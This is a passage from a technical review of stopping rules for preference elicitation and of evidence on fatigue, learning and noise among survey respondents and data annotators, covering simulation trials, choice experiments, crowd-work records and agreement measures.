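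Random queries took 958 to reach the target, and queries chosen by information gain took 563. Park and Collins' own method took 413, a little less than half as many as random queries. But the target included pairs of nearly equal value. When they tested only pairs at least 0.08 apart on the simulation's scale, their method needed about 50 queries, which shortened the session by almost nine-tenths, from nearly 14 hours to 1 hour 40 minutes.

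### When some answers are wrong

Bourdache and colleagues tested their minimax expected regret rule on simulated respondents who made mistakes. In each of 50 random problems, the system had to select from 100 items within a weight limit. The items had scores on five criteria, but the respondent's preferences depended on only one of them. The researchers added random noise to the respondent's comparisons so that 0%, 16% or 24% of the answers were wrong.

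When the session ended, after at most 15 queries, the average recommendation was worth at least 98% as much as the best selection if 16% of the answers were wrong, and at least 96% as much if 24% were wrong.

For comparison, the trials also included an earlier method that treats every answer as correct and narrows the range of possible preferences accordingly. At the 24% error rate, it asked fewer questions, but its recommendation was never worth more than 94% of the best selection, and in three-quarters of the problems it was worth 90% or less. From the sixth query onwards, the error-tolerant method's recommendation was worth at least 95% of the best selection in three-quarters of the problems.

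Comparing the two methods by the number of questions alone would have favored the worse one. As in the job example, a wrong answer lowers the minimax regret just as a correct one does.

The 24% error rate was also less severe than it sounds, because the simulated respondent erred mostly on close comparisons, as is usual with the probit model. A distracted person who picks the wrong option a quarter of the time, even when the other is far better, would do more damage.

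The rule did less well on a second set of problems, which involved allocating shared resources to 50 people. At the least favourable noise level, the average score stayed at about 0.86 from the fourth query onward, on a scale where the best possible allocation scores 1. A rule that stops when regret is stable, instead of when it is low, can therefore stop at a recommendation well short of the best one.

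### Counting the cost of each question

Bıyık and colleagues tested their information-gain rule on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task they simulated 100 users and tracked the total information gained minus the total query cost. In all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where this difference was highest, both when every query cost the same and when pairs that differed mainly in one feature cost less.

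The result is weaker than it looks because, as the section on value of information explained, they tuned the query cost to the point where learning levelled off for other simulated users. They counted learning as having levelled off once the match between the estimated and true preferences had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. With the cost set this way, the rule is almost bound to stop at about that point for similar users.

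The rule stops when the next query is no longer worth asking. The total balance also peaks at that point, unless later queries become worthwhile again. The trial suggests that this exception made little difference in these four tasks, at least among the queries the robot would have chosen, so the flaw in the optimality theorem may matter little there. But the trial doesn't show that people would want the questions to stop at that point, or that the rule is better than asking everyone the same number of questions.

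Bıyık and colleagues also ran studies with 15 people using the simulators and 12 using a real robot arm. They gave each participant a fixed sequence of 30 questions in each experiment, so these studies didn't test the stopping rule.

A fairer test takes the cost from outside and scores several rules with it. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, did this for a related problem, when to stop buying labels for a classifier. The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its classifiers were simple ones, and its questions had factual answers that were already on file. But it compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets, with 30 random splits of each, and scored them in money:

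total cost = (labels × price per label) + (error rate × predictions × cost per error)

The cheapest rule depended on how much a label cost relative to an error. When labels were expensive, the best rules stopped while accuracy was still rising fast. At intermediate prices, the best rule was usually one that stopped once successive versions of the classifier made almost all the same predictions. When labels were cheap, it was better to continue until the predictions stopped changing entirely or the classifier's overall uncertainty was close to zero.

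Two of their examples show how far apart these prices can be. A radiologist's label for a mammogram costs an estimated $13.60, a mistake costs $10,742, and the classifier will examine 336,000 mammograms. One extra percentage point of accuracy is then worth about $36 million, or 2.7 million labels. For an advertiser who pays $1 per label and loses $20 per mistake over 2,000 predictions, the same improvement is worth $400, or 400 labels. Rules that stopped late did best for the mammograms, and rules that stopped as accuracy levelled off did best for the advertiser.

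Xie and colleagues used a similar score, regret plus total cost, to test their index rule in trials first made public in 2025. These trials query functions, so nobody has to read a question or decide on an answer. In the more realistic trials, each "answer" is the measured error of a machine-learning model with particular settings, and the cost is the estimated time to train that model.

One study compared seven stopping rules on recorded results from 35 datasets, at three levels of cost and with two matching methods of choosing what to test. Depending on the cost and the method, the study's own rule was among the best three on 21 to 28 datasets and came first on 7 to 14. If all seven rules were equally good, we would expect it to be among the best three on about 15 datasets and first on about 5.

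Taking costs into account therefore seems to help, but not in every case. On two of three further datasets, which involved choosing the size of a neural network, a pair of much cruder rules had lower total costs. One of them stops when the best result hasn't changed for five tests.

### Sessions that never end

Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 stopping rules, and only six stopped in every test. One of the others, which requires the classifier to be almost certain about every remaining example, stopped in 11% of its runs. A single ambiguous example is enough to prevent such a rule from stopping, much as a near-tie can prevent a rule based on a confidence threshold from stopping.

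How researchers score unfinished runs can decide which rule looks best. When Pullar-Strecker and colleagues ignored those runs, the rule that stopped 11% of the time appeared to perform well, despite stopping on only one of the nine datasets. They preferred to penalise each unfinished run by giving it the lowest accuracy and highest label count of any rule on that dataset.

Whether a session ends can also depend on how the system chooses its questions. Xie and colleagues capped their benchmark runs at 200 tests. Their rule stopped before the cap in 584 of 600 runs with either of the two matching methods of choosing tests, but often reached it with two other common methods. This is probably because the rule stops only when no remaining test is worth its cost, and a method that chooses tests on other grounds may leave the worthwhile ones undone. Designers should therefore test a stopping rule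 together with the method of choosing questions.

A stopping rule can also require more accuracy than the system's model can reach. Park and Collins gave their simulated users nonlinear preferences. For example, a user might like more support from the device up to a point and dislike it beyond that. With a linear model, the error rate levelled off above 10% however many queries the system asked, while with a flexible model it kept falling. A rule that required an error rate of 10% would never have stopped with the linear model.

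### Respondents who fit the model too well

In most of these trials, the simulated respondent answers according to the same choice model that the system uses to interpret the answers. Bıyık and colleagues use the logistic model for both, and Bourdache and colleagues use a model with normally distributed noise for both. Regan and Boutilier's system is designed for error-free answers, and their simulated respondents make no errors. The prenatal trial is a partial exception, because real women supplied the utilities, but a computer answered for them without error.

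Simulating respondents who are as reliable as the system assumes makes the rules look more dependable than they would be with people. The 95% confidence rule for plans A and B had an error rate of 3.3% when the respondent's reliability was 0.8, as the system assumed. If the reliability is 0.6 and the system still assumes 0.8, the rule recommends the worse plan in 26% of sessions. Under this mismatch, sessions take only 5.6 queries on average, and the system reports at least 95% confidence every time.

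Xie and colleagues tested their rule in both situations. When they drew random functions from the same statistical model that their system used, the rule's total cost was close to the lowest achievable by choosing the stopping point in hindsight, even for functions of eight variables. On the recorded machine-learning results, which don't follow the model exactly, the rule did well overall but came first on fewer than half of the datasets.

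Some mismatches do little harm. Park and Collins kept their system's assumptions fixed and varied the type of function that generated the users' preferences and physical responses. After 1,000 queries, the error rate was between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four types, including the one the system assumed. But the error rate rose sharply when they left out some features that users cared about. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. A system can't ask about a feature missing from its model, and its posterior may still narrow enough for it to stop.

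Simulations can also miss differences in how hard the questions are. In the prenatal trial, the first question was on average 0.41 away from the probability at which the woman would have found the two choices equally good, and the third was 0.13 away. Chajewska and colleagues note that people make the most errors close to that point, but the computer answered both questions perfectly.

None of these simulated respondents gets tired. Park and Collins' simulated users answer their 413th query, after almost 14 hours with the device, as reliably as their first. Because extra questions never make later answers worse, the trials favour tight thresholds and rules that require proof before stopping. Chajewska and colleagues expected their short sessions to improve real decisions by avoiding errors from fatigue, but that benefit can't appear in a trial where every answer is right.

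## Experiments that vary how many questions people answer

Simulated respondents don't tire, so measuring fatigue requires experiments on people. Economists have run most of these, asking people to make a series of choices and testing whether the later ones are more random.

### How choices reveal randomness

In a *discrete choice experiment*, each query shows two or more options that differ in several features, and the respondent picks one. Researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. In *Discrete choice experiments*, Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025) note that asking people directly what matters to them works less well, since they may not know what influences them or may not want to admit it.

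In *Balancing the rota*, Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,449 nurses in the UK to each make 12 choices between pairs of shift patterns. The patterns differed in pay, night work, weekends off, shift length, predictability and how often nurses could request particular shifts. In the fitted model, having no whole weekends off lowers utility by 0.790 compared with having at least two a month, and working only nights lowers it by 1.113 compared with working only days. If two patterns differ only in whether they offer no whole weekends off or at least two a month, the model predicts that 69% of nurses will choose the one with weekends off.

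Tired nurses would choose more randomly. The *scale parameter*, s, measures how closely choices follow the utilities, as β does in the logistic model from the first section. If s falls from 1 to 0.5, the share choosing weekends off falls from 69% to 60%, and the share avoiding night-only work falls from 75% to 64%. The ratio between the utilities doesn't change, so tired nurses would still appear to mind night-only work about 1.4 times as much as losing their weekends. Many studies instead report the *error variance*, which is proportional to 1/s², so halving s quadruples it.

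Researchers can estimate utilities only relative to the randomness in people's choices, so they set s to 1 for the first query or group of queries and estimate later values relative to that. A fall in s suggests fatigue or boredom, which look the same in the choices, and a rise suggests that respondents are learning.

### Separating fatigue from difficult questions

If everyone answers the same queries in the same order, a fall in scale may only mean that the later queries are harder. The logistic model allows for options that are close in utility, but not for pairs that are confusing for other reasons. Shuffling the order for each respondent solves this, because every query then comes early for some people and late for others, and differences in difficulty average out. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, doubt that most earlier studies of fatigue did this.

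A system that chooses each query based on the previous answers can't randomize the order of its queries. In the prenatal trial, for instance, the third question was harder than the first, so a real respondent would probably have made more mistakes on it even without being more tired. Records of such sessions are therefore poor evidence about fatigue, unless the system also inserts some fixed queries at random positions.

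Researchers can also randomise the length of the survey to see whether a longer one puts people off or changes the conclusions. This is a less sensitive test of late fatigue, because it usually compares all the answers from a long survey with all those from a short one. If people tire only after the twelfth of 17 choices, most of the answers in the long survey are unaffected by fatigue.

### Longer questionnaires

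For *How much is too much?*, Carlsson and Martinsson (2006) mailed a survey about power cuts to randomly selected Swedes. In each question, respondents chose between two electricity contracts with different fees and different numbers of power cuts over five years. One version of the survey had 12 choices and went to 1,200 people, while another had 24 and went to 800.

The difference in preferences between the two versions was not statistically significant. The extra length mainly reduced the response rate, from 39.2% for the shorter version to 33.1% for the longer one. Even so, the longer version brought in about 70% more answers per letter sent.

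In both versions, answers were more random in the second half. Fatigue could explain this, but the first half was about power cuts in winter and the second about the rest of the year, and Carlsson and Martinsson point out that people may be surer what they want in winter. Their model implies that the typical error was about 30% larger in the second half, whether that half began at the seventh choice or the thirteenth. This favours the seasonal explanation, because fatigue should have had more effect in the version with twice as many choices.

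Bech and colleagues (2010) gave different respondents between 5 and 17 choices. According to Hess and colleagues, the error variance was slightly higher with 17 choices than with 5, but people with nine choices answered more consistently than people with five. This could mean that respondents improve over the first few choices and deteriorate later. An earlier experiment on choosing flights, cited by Carlsson and Martinsson, varied the number of choices from 4 to 32 and found only small differences in the estimated preferences.

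On average, people given 20 or 30 choices express much the same preferences as people given far fewer. This is more reassuring for a researcher studying a population's preferences than for a system that must decide on behalf of one person, because extra random errors largely cancel out across hundreds of respondents but not within a single short session.

### Looking for a decline within the session

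The usual argument for short surveys rests on a 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, in which people made 13 choices on average and 16 at most. The scale fell significantly as they made more choices. The study used a single dataset. Daly later joined Hess and colleagues to test the result on five surveys about travel in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia, which provided nine samples with about 7,200 respondents. Each person made 8 to 16 choices, in random order.

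None of the nine samples showed a steady decline in scale. In one of three samples from a study of toll roads in Atlanta, the scale rose, especially after the fourth choice. In most of the others, it moved up and down without a clear trend. Allowing for these movements barely changed the estimates of how much people would pay for a faster journey.

The evidence is weaker for the longer surveys. Every sample of more than 1,000 people comes from a survey with at most eight choices. The three samples with 16 choices had only 205 to 304 people each, so the estimate for each position relies on a few hundred answers and could miss a modest decline.

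The Danish survey also shows that a high scale doesn't always mean good answers. Among people who weren't commuting, the scale was high on the first choice because so many picked the left-hand option that their answers were easy to predict. Travel time had no significant effect on that choice. The scale dropped sharply afterward, when they began to weigh time against cost, so the drop could be mistaken for fatigue.

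Predictable answers can be misleading late in a session too. A tired respondent who always picks the cheapest option is consistent, so the scale may rise even though they have stopped considering anything else. In several of the travel samples, people became more sensitive to cost as the survey went on. Hess and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been discovering their true preferences, but accept that concentrating on a few features could also be a sign of fatigue.

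Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, did find a decline. They asked 1,799 members of a British online panel to compare pairs of imagined lives, each lasting one, five or ten years in a described state of health, followed by death. Everyone made 15 choices in three blocks of five, and the researchers rotated the blocks so that each came first for some people, second for others and last for the rest.

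The scale fell to 0.92 in the second block and 0.87 in the third, so the error variance was 18% and 33% higher, respectively, than in the first. This is a small change in reliability. A respondent who was right 80% of the time on a comparison in the first block would be right 77% of the time in the third, and each answer would multiply the odds by 3.3 instead of 4. The values the researchers calculated for different health states hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.985 between the first block and the last.

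These people may have tired when the travellers didn't because choosing between ten years of severe pain and one year of milder illness is more demanding than choosing between two routes to work. They also answered online, which may be another reason. *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008) compared people who answered questions about high-speed internet services by post and online. The postal answers stayed consistent throughout, while the online answers got worse. But these were separate samples, so the difference may be due to the people rather than the medium. Some of the travel surveys were also online and showed no decline.

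### The first answers can be the noisiest

In other experiments, answers improve as people answer more questions. In *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues (2021) showed 1,005 Finns eight descriptions of life as a carer, each made up of seven statements. For each description, respondents picked the best, worst, second best and second worst statements, making 32 choices each. The scale was 1.069 times as high for the last four descriptions as for the first four, which would raise a reliability of 0.8 to about 0.81.

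How carefully people worked mattered more than how many questions they had already answered. People who spent more than six and a half minutes on the choices had a scale 1.24 times as high as those who were quicker.

Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, distinguish learning how the questions work from learning what one wants. The economist Charles Plott argued that people may start without stable preferences and form them through practice. If he is right, people may answer the same question differently later because they have learned more about what they want.

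Learning often comes before fatigue. In studies reviewed by Hess and colleagues, the turning point came after six choices in one experiment and after nine in another, while in a third, learning dominated the first ten of 16 choices. In another experiment with 16 choices, the last answer was the most reliable. Even in an experiment with 96 choices, the scale rose before it fell. These differences make it hard to recommend a single safe number of queries.

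People within one experiment differ too. Campbell and colleagues studied choices about protecting rare fish around Lough Melvin in Ireland, and estimated what share of respondents followed each pattern of answering. About two-thirds had stable preferences and answered with equal consistency from start to finish. Most of the others changed both early and late, in a way that suggests learning followed by fatigue. An average over all respondents can therefore look flat even when a substantial minority improve and then get worse.

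One argument against very short sessions is that respondents may still be getting used to the questions when they end. Under the 95% confidence rule for plans A and B, about 40% of sessions ended after two answers. If a respondent's reliability is only 0.7 at that stage, two "A" answers justify a probability of 0.89, not the 0.96 that the system calculates, so the rule would stop before reaching 95% confidence, based on the least reliable answers of the session.

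Bansback and colleagues tested short sessions more directly. They compared three ways of collecting 9,000 answers: five each from 1,800 people, ten each from 900, or 15 each from 600. They concluded that ten or 15 answers each were better than five, although they judged this by eye from plots of the estimated health values. Learning can't explain this, since the first five answers were the least random. Everyone had completed a practice question beforehand, which may have cleared up any early confusion. If so, a designer could avoid noisy early answers by adding a practice question instead of lengthening the session.

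The nurses' study shows how hard it can be to tell learning from fatigue. Dall'Ora and colleagues added each choice's position to their model, which improved the fit by more than chance would explain, but made each observed choice less than 0.1% more probable on average. Over the 12 choices, nurses became more averse to losing their weekends, but their views on night work and pay stayed about the same.

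Carelessness alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because it lowers the scale, which weakens every preference in the same proportion. The nurses may have worked out how much weekends mattered to them, or they may have got tired and concentrated on one feature that was easy to compare. Dall'Ora and colleagues also mention strategic answers, and say that their design can't separate these explanations. They describe two versions of the questionnaire but don't mention shuffling the choices within each version, so differences between the questions may also have contributed.

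### Breaks and changes of task

If fatigue builds up during a session, a break might restore some of the lost reliability. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested very short breaks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The tasks were rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge database entries, and identifying the subjects of images. For each task, 30 people worked without breaks, 30 had breaks with a gambling game that paid nothing on average, and 30 had breaks with a comic to read. Everyone had at least an hour of work available and could leave at any time.

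Read in the usual way, the regression results imply these effects on the number of tasks each person completed:

| Work | Average without breaks | With the game | With the comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating articles | 5 | 3.0 times as many (p = 0.002) | 4.6 times as many (p < 0.001) |
| Merging entries | 13 | 1.3 times as many (p = 0.45) | 2.8 times as many (p = 0.006) |
| Identifying images | 48 | 0.5 times as many (p = 0.04) | 1.5 times as many (p = 0.29) |

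Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the breaks had no effect. The comic clearly kept people working longer on the two slower tasks. The game may have driven people away from the image task, perhaps because it interrupted quick, easy work. That result is less certain because, with six comparisons, at least one would have a p below 0.05 about a quarter of the time by chance.

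The breaks gave the researchers more answers but had no significant effect on accuracy. A comic is a small reward as well as a rest, so people may have stayed for the next comic rather than because they felt refreshed. In preference elicitation, a break like this could prolong a session without making the later answers more trustworthy.

In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) gave people sequences of small writing tasks and found that they completed simple tasks faster when the previous task was of the same type. Most preference queries are also simple, so mixing them with other work to relieve boredom might slow respondents down.

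### Labelling in the laboratory

Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, report that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. To compare a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet, they had ten employees of a technology company label conversations between customers and a chatbot for 25 minutes with each, in a session of about 75 minutes.

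This is weak evidence for a one-hour limit. The remark about fatigue comes in the conclusion, with no measurement to support it, and the two blocks add up to only 50 minutes of labelling. All ten participants completed more labels in the second block than in the first, whichever tool they used first. Henley and Piorkowski take this as a sign of learning. Participants may instead have worked less carefully, but the study had no correct labels to check their work against.

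Faster work can also be more accurate. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), paid annotators took an average of two and a half to three seconds per image. As they labelled more images, they got faster and their accuracy tended to rise. Most of the improvement was on images that showed no barrier, so some annotators may have just become more likely to answer "no barrier". Still, a system that treated every increase in speed as fatigue would have stopped many of these people while they were improving.

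### Short sessions and missing people

Most choice experiments have between 5 and 30 questions and take a few minutes. The nurses took a median of 7.2 minutes, and the Finns took a median of 8.7 minutes to make their choices. These experiments suggest that fatigue will usually be mild for people answering a dozen questions on a website or in a clinic.

Paid annotators work much longer. Those in *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of labelled memes, worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks. At 56 seconds per comparison, the speed of the professional annotators in the first section, an annotator would make more than 380 comparisons in six hours of labelling. Finding no decline over 16 choices is almost no evidence about what happens by the three-hundredth.

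Choice experiments also tend to lose the people who tire most. Of the 2,310 people who started the health choices, 106 dropped out before the end. Bansback and colleagues excluded another 396 because they finished the whole survey in under three minutes. Both groups probably included people who had lost interest, so the true decline may be larger than the measured one. The postal survey in Sweden lost such people even earlier, since anyone put off by 24 choices could throw the questionnaire away.

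*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), an experiment with paid image labelling, had the same difficulty. In the condition designed to make the work feel most pointless, 4% more people left, and the researchers presumed that those who left would have labelled far less accurately than those who stayed.

Suppose 100 people start a session with a reliability of 0.85. Halfway through, 20 of them tire and their reliability falls to 0.6, while the other 80 don't change. If everyone stays, average reliability in the second half is 0.80. If ten of the tired people leave, the average among those who remain is 0.82. If all 20 leave, it is 0.85, and the experiment shows no fatigue.

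## Records of annotators at work

Labelling projects can run for months and usually store every answer, often with the time it arrived, so their records can show changes that a short choice experiment would miss. The causes of those changes are harder to identify, because projects rarely randomise how much work each annotator does or when they do it.

### Accuracy, agreement and self-agreement

One of the three main ways researchers judge labels is *accuracy*, the share of answers that match a known correct answer. For preferences, designers can measure accuracy only on *attention checks*, extra questions with an obvious answer. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, included fictional kidney patients who would lose ten years of life from a transplant.

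Agreement between people needs no answer key. The usual measure is *κ* (kappa), which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Versions of κ differ in how they define chance. Randolph's κ treats all labels as equally likely, so with five labels chance agreement is 0.2. Cohen's κ uses how often each annotator picks each label. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of a writing habit in language technology papers, two annotators gave the same label 73.6% of the time. Cohen's κ was only 0.18, because both found most of the sentences acceptable and would often have agreed by chance. Randolph's κ for the study's three labels would be 0.60.

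Agreement doesn't reveal errors that annotators share. If two bored annotators both label every tweet "neutral", Randolph's κ is a perfect 1. Agreement also falls when annotators have different tastes, however carefully they answer.

*Self-agreement* is how often someone gives the same answer when a question is repeated. It suits preferences best because it compares people only with themselves. But someone who consistently follows a careless rule, such as always clicking on the left, will also score well. Swapping the two options when the question is repeated exposes that particular rule, because the person will then contradict themselves. Self-agreement also doesn't show whether a changed answer was a slip or a change of mind.

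### Crowd workers over several months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studies three jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all part of a project to describe images in detail. It reports accuracy for workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five hours or more.

| Job | Period | All workers | With 100+ tasks | Accuracy at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
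| Describing parts of an image | 9 months | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 3 months | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 3 months | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues put the average drop at 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The drop appears even smaller in the table, which shows small falls in two jobs and a small rise in the third. The workers who checked answers became about 25% faster.

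The jobs were open only to people in the United States whose earlier employers had approved at least 95% of their work. The accuracy figures cover only workers who did at least 100 tasks, which was 25% of the workers in the first job, 6% in the second and 5% in the third. The figures therefore leave out anyone who tired of the work and quit before reaching 100 tasks.

Hata and colleagues provide good evidence that persistent workers don't wear out over weeks, but weak evidence about fatigue within one session. They measured each worker's progress as a percentage of all the tasks that person ever did, often over several weeks, so any one stretch of that scale can include the beginnings and ends of many sessions. If a worker's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% during every session and recovered overnight, the curve would still be flat at about 90%.

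The accuracy measure did not capture one decline in effort. A description counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it judged it true, and some workers learned to write phrases that were true of almost any picture. Hata and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions did this.

They also ran an experiment to find out whether workers do only as much as they need to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a strict standard (96% correct on recent attention checks) or a lenient one (70%). Some could see their score and others could not. Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

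The strict standard changed who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%. Many of them may have been good workers, because the score covered the last 30 checks and two mistakes were enough to fail. Someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 45% chance of making at least two mistakes in 30 checks.

Workers differed from each other much more than they changed over time. Among people who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks, which take about 20 minutes in total, predicted accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone was average gave an error of 6.9 points.

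### The few who fade within a session

Average accuracy can hide large changes in a few annotators. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* looked for such changes in CIFAR-10H, a record of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small images in one sequence, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers (0.7%) were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the second hundred images than on the first.

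Most of those 18 declines are probably real. If everyone had been right 95% of the time throughout, chance would have produced only one or two. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so the images don't explain the declines either. If everyone's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 90%, a hundred or more workers would have crossed the 10-point line, so the whole group can't have declined that much. But a general fall of about two points would be hard to rule out.

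The researchers picked three of these 18 as examples because they drifted clearly and in different ways. Two appeared in the first section. The third was accurate for about 100 images, fell to around 15% accuracy for the next 20, and then recovered.

That worker passed nine of the ten attention checks. Half of the 18 met the official standard of passing 75% of the checks. With 10 checks among 200 images, a lapse lasting 20 images will include only about one check, so passing the checks is weak evidence that someone paid attention throughout. This is a problem for preference tasks, where attention checks may be the only questions with a right answer.

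### A team of three whose agreement fell

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Three native Setswana-speaking students labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After 65 practice tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

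Randolph's κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Pairs of students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. κ for the whole project was 0.76, which is conventionally rated "excellent", so that figure alone would have hidden the decline.

Harder tweets probably didn't cause the decline in agreement, since agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana. Speed doesn't explain the decline either. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet during practice to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on the others.

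The best predictor was the time between the first and last of the three labels for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

**Fatigue.** The main evidence for fatigue is that runs of identical labels grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. The trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as labelling on autopilot. But run length also depends on how common each label is. With the final mix of labels (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), a random order would give runs averaging about 1.6. If 55% of an annotator's labels were negative, 35% neutral and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.8 even if the annotator chose every label carefully.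 A batch with more negative tweets could therefore lengthen the runs.

The workload was also light. At nine seconds per tweet, 500 tweets take an hour and a quarter, and the students spread the seventh batch over a month. They may well have lost interest, but so little work is unlikely to have exhausted them.

The fifth batch coincided with the end of a university quarter, when tests and deadlines pile up, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. This could explain why the students worked at different times and perhaps with less attention. If so, the decline had little to do with how many tweets they had already labelled.

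Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. If each student gradually changed where they drew that line, labels from different weeks would match less often. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that future projects repeat a few practice tweets at the start of each batch, which would reveal such a shift.

**Working side by side.** The timing casts doubt on Abdulmumin and colleagues' description of the work as independent, although the software didn't show the students one another's labels. All three labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, but the gap was between a minute and an hour for only 120. People who work separately don't stay that close for long. If one takes 10 seconds per tweet and another takes 12, they are a minute apart after 30 tweets. The students probably went through many of the early tweets together, and they may have discussed them.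 Otherwise, a κ of 0.98 would be surprising, because negative and neutral tweets can be hard to tell apart.

If so, much of the decline comes from agreement that was artificially high at the start. Suppose the students labelled two-thirds of a batch within a minute of one another and the rest within a day. The figures in the table would then give a κ of about 0.92, the same as in the first batch. If they labelled every item more than a day apart, κ would be 0.65, not far above the 0.60 in the seventh batch. This doesn't prove that timing was the cause, because other things changed over the same weeks as the gaps grew. A better test would be to compare, within a single batch, items labelled close together in time with items labelled far apart.

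Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They advise projects to have all annotators complete each batch within about 48 hours, or even in shared live sessions. But if the students agreed because they conferred, following this advice would raise κ without improving the labels.

### Asking the same person again

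Repeated questions avoid this problem, because the second answer comes from the same person. In the study of the writing habit, the first annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the second on 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator switched to "annoying" about as often as away from it, and the second made only two changes involving that label, both to it, so neither set of repeats shows a clear trend.

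The annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other. One marked 91 sentences as annoying and the other 66, but only 19 sentences annoyed both. If the disagreement were just carelessness, each annotator's repeat labels should have been nearly as inconsistent. Both annotators helped write the paper and probably took more care than a typical paid annotator.

The repeats did not reveal that the second annotator's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches, because each repeat came from the same batch as its original. However, the rise amounts to only three or four sentences in 80.

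*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a similar contrast when people rated how alike two chatbot replies were. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again much later in reverse order, but agreement between people was modest. Krippendorff's α (a measure of agreement like κ that suits rating scales) was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form.

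**Preferences between chatbot replies.** In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If errors are independent, this implies a reliability of 0.8, the value in the example of plans A and B. People chose the same reply again in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had first called it "slightly better", and in 34 of the other 46. The reliability estimate is rough because the sample is small and some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

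The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply "much better". This gives cleaner data but leaves out the close comparisons, which a system needs the most questions to settle.

Agreement between people is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people each judge ten pairs of chatbot replies, with three people per pair. Krippendorff's α was 0.25, and the new labels matched those in the original dataset 59% of the time. If a designer treated every mismatch as an error, the implied reliability would be 0.71, and each answer would multiply the odds by about 2.5 instead of 4. A system with that setting would ask too many questions if some of the mismatches were differences in taste. The study had no repeated pairs, so it can't show how many mismatches were of that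 kind.

**Moral choices.** *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Each person made 60 comparisons per session for up to five sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new random order. On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when they found the choice difficult.

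The hardest kidney cases were about as unstable as the comparisons of chatbot replies, where self-agreement was 68%. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, as in those kidney cases, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Few of these changes were accidental selections. In the larger of the two earlier kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials, but on the controversial cases they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time.

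Some people's preferences, or their ways of deciding, also seem to have changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and found that two models for the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Steady random error would produce the same disagreement however far apart the sessions were. Some participants used fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, much as the simulated respondents in the first section did to save effort. We can't tell from the real participants' answers whether they were also saving effort or had decided that fewer things matter.

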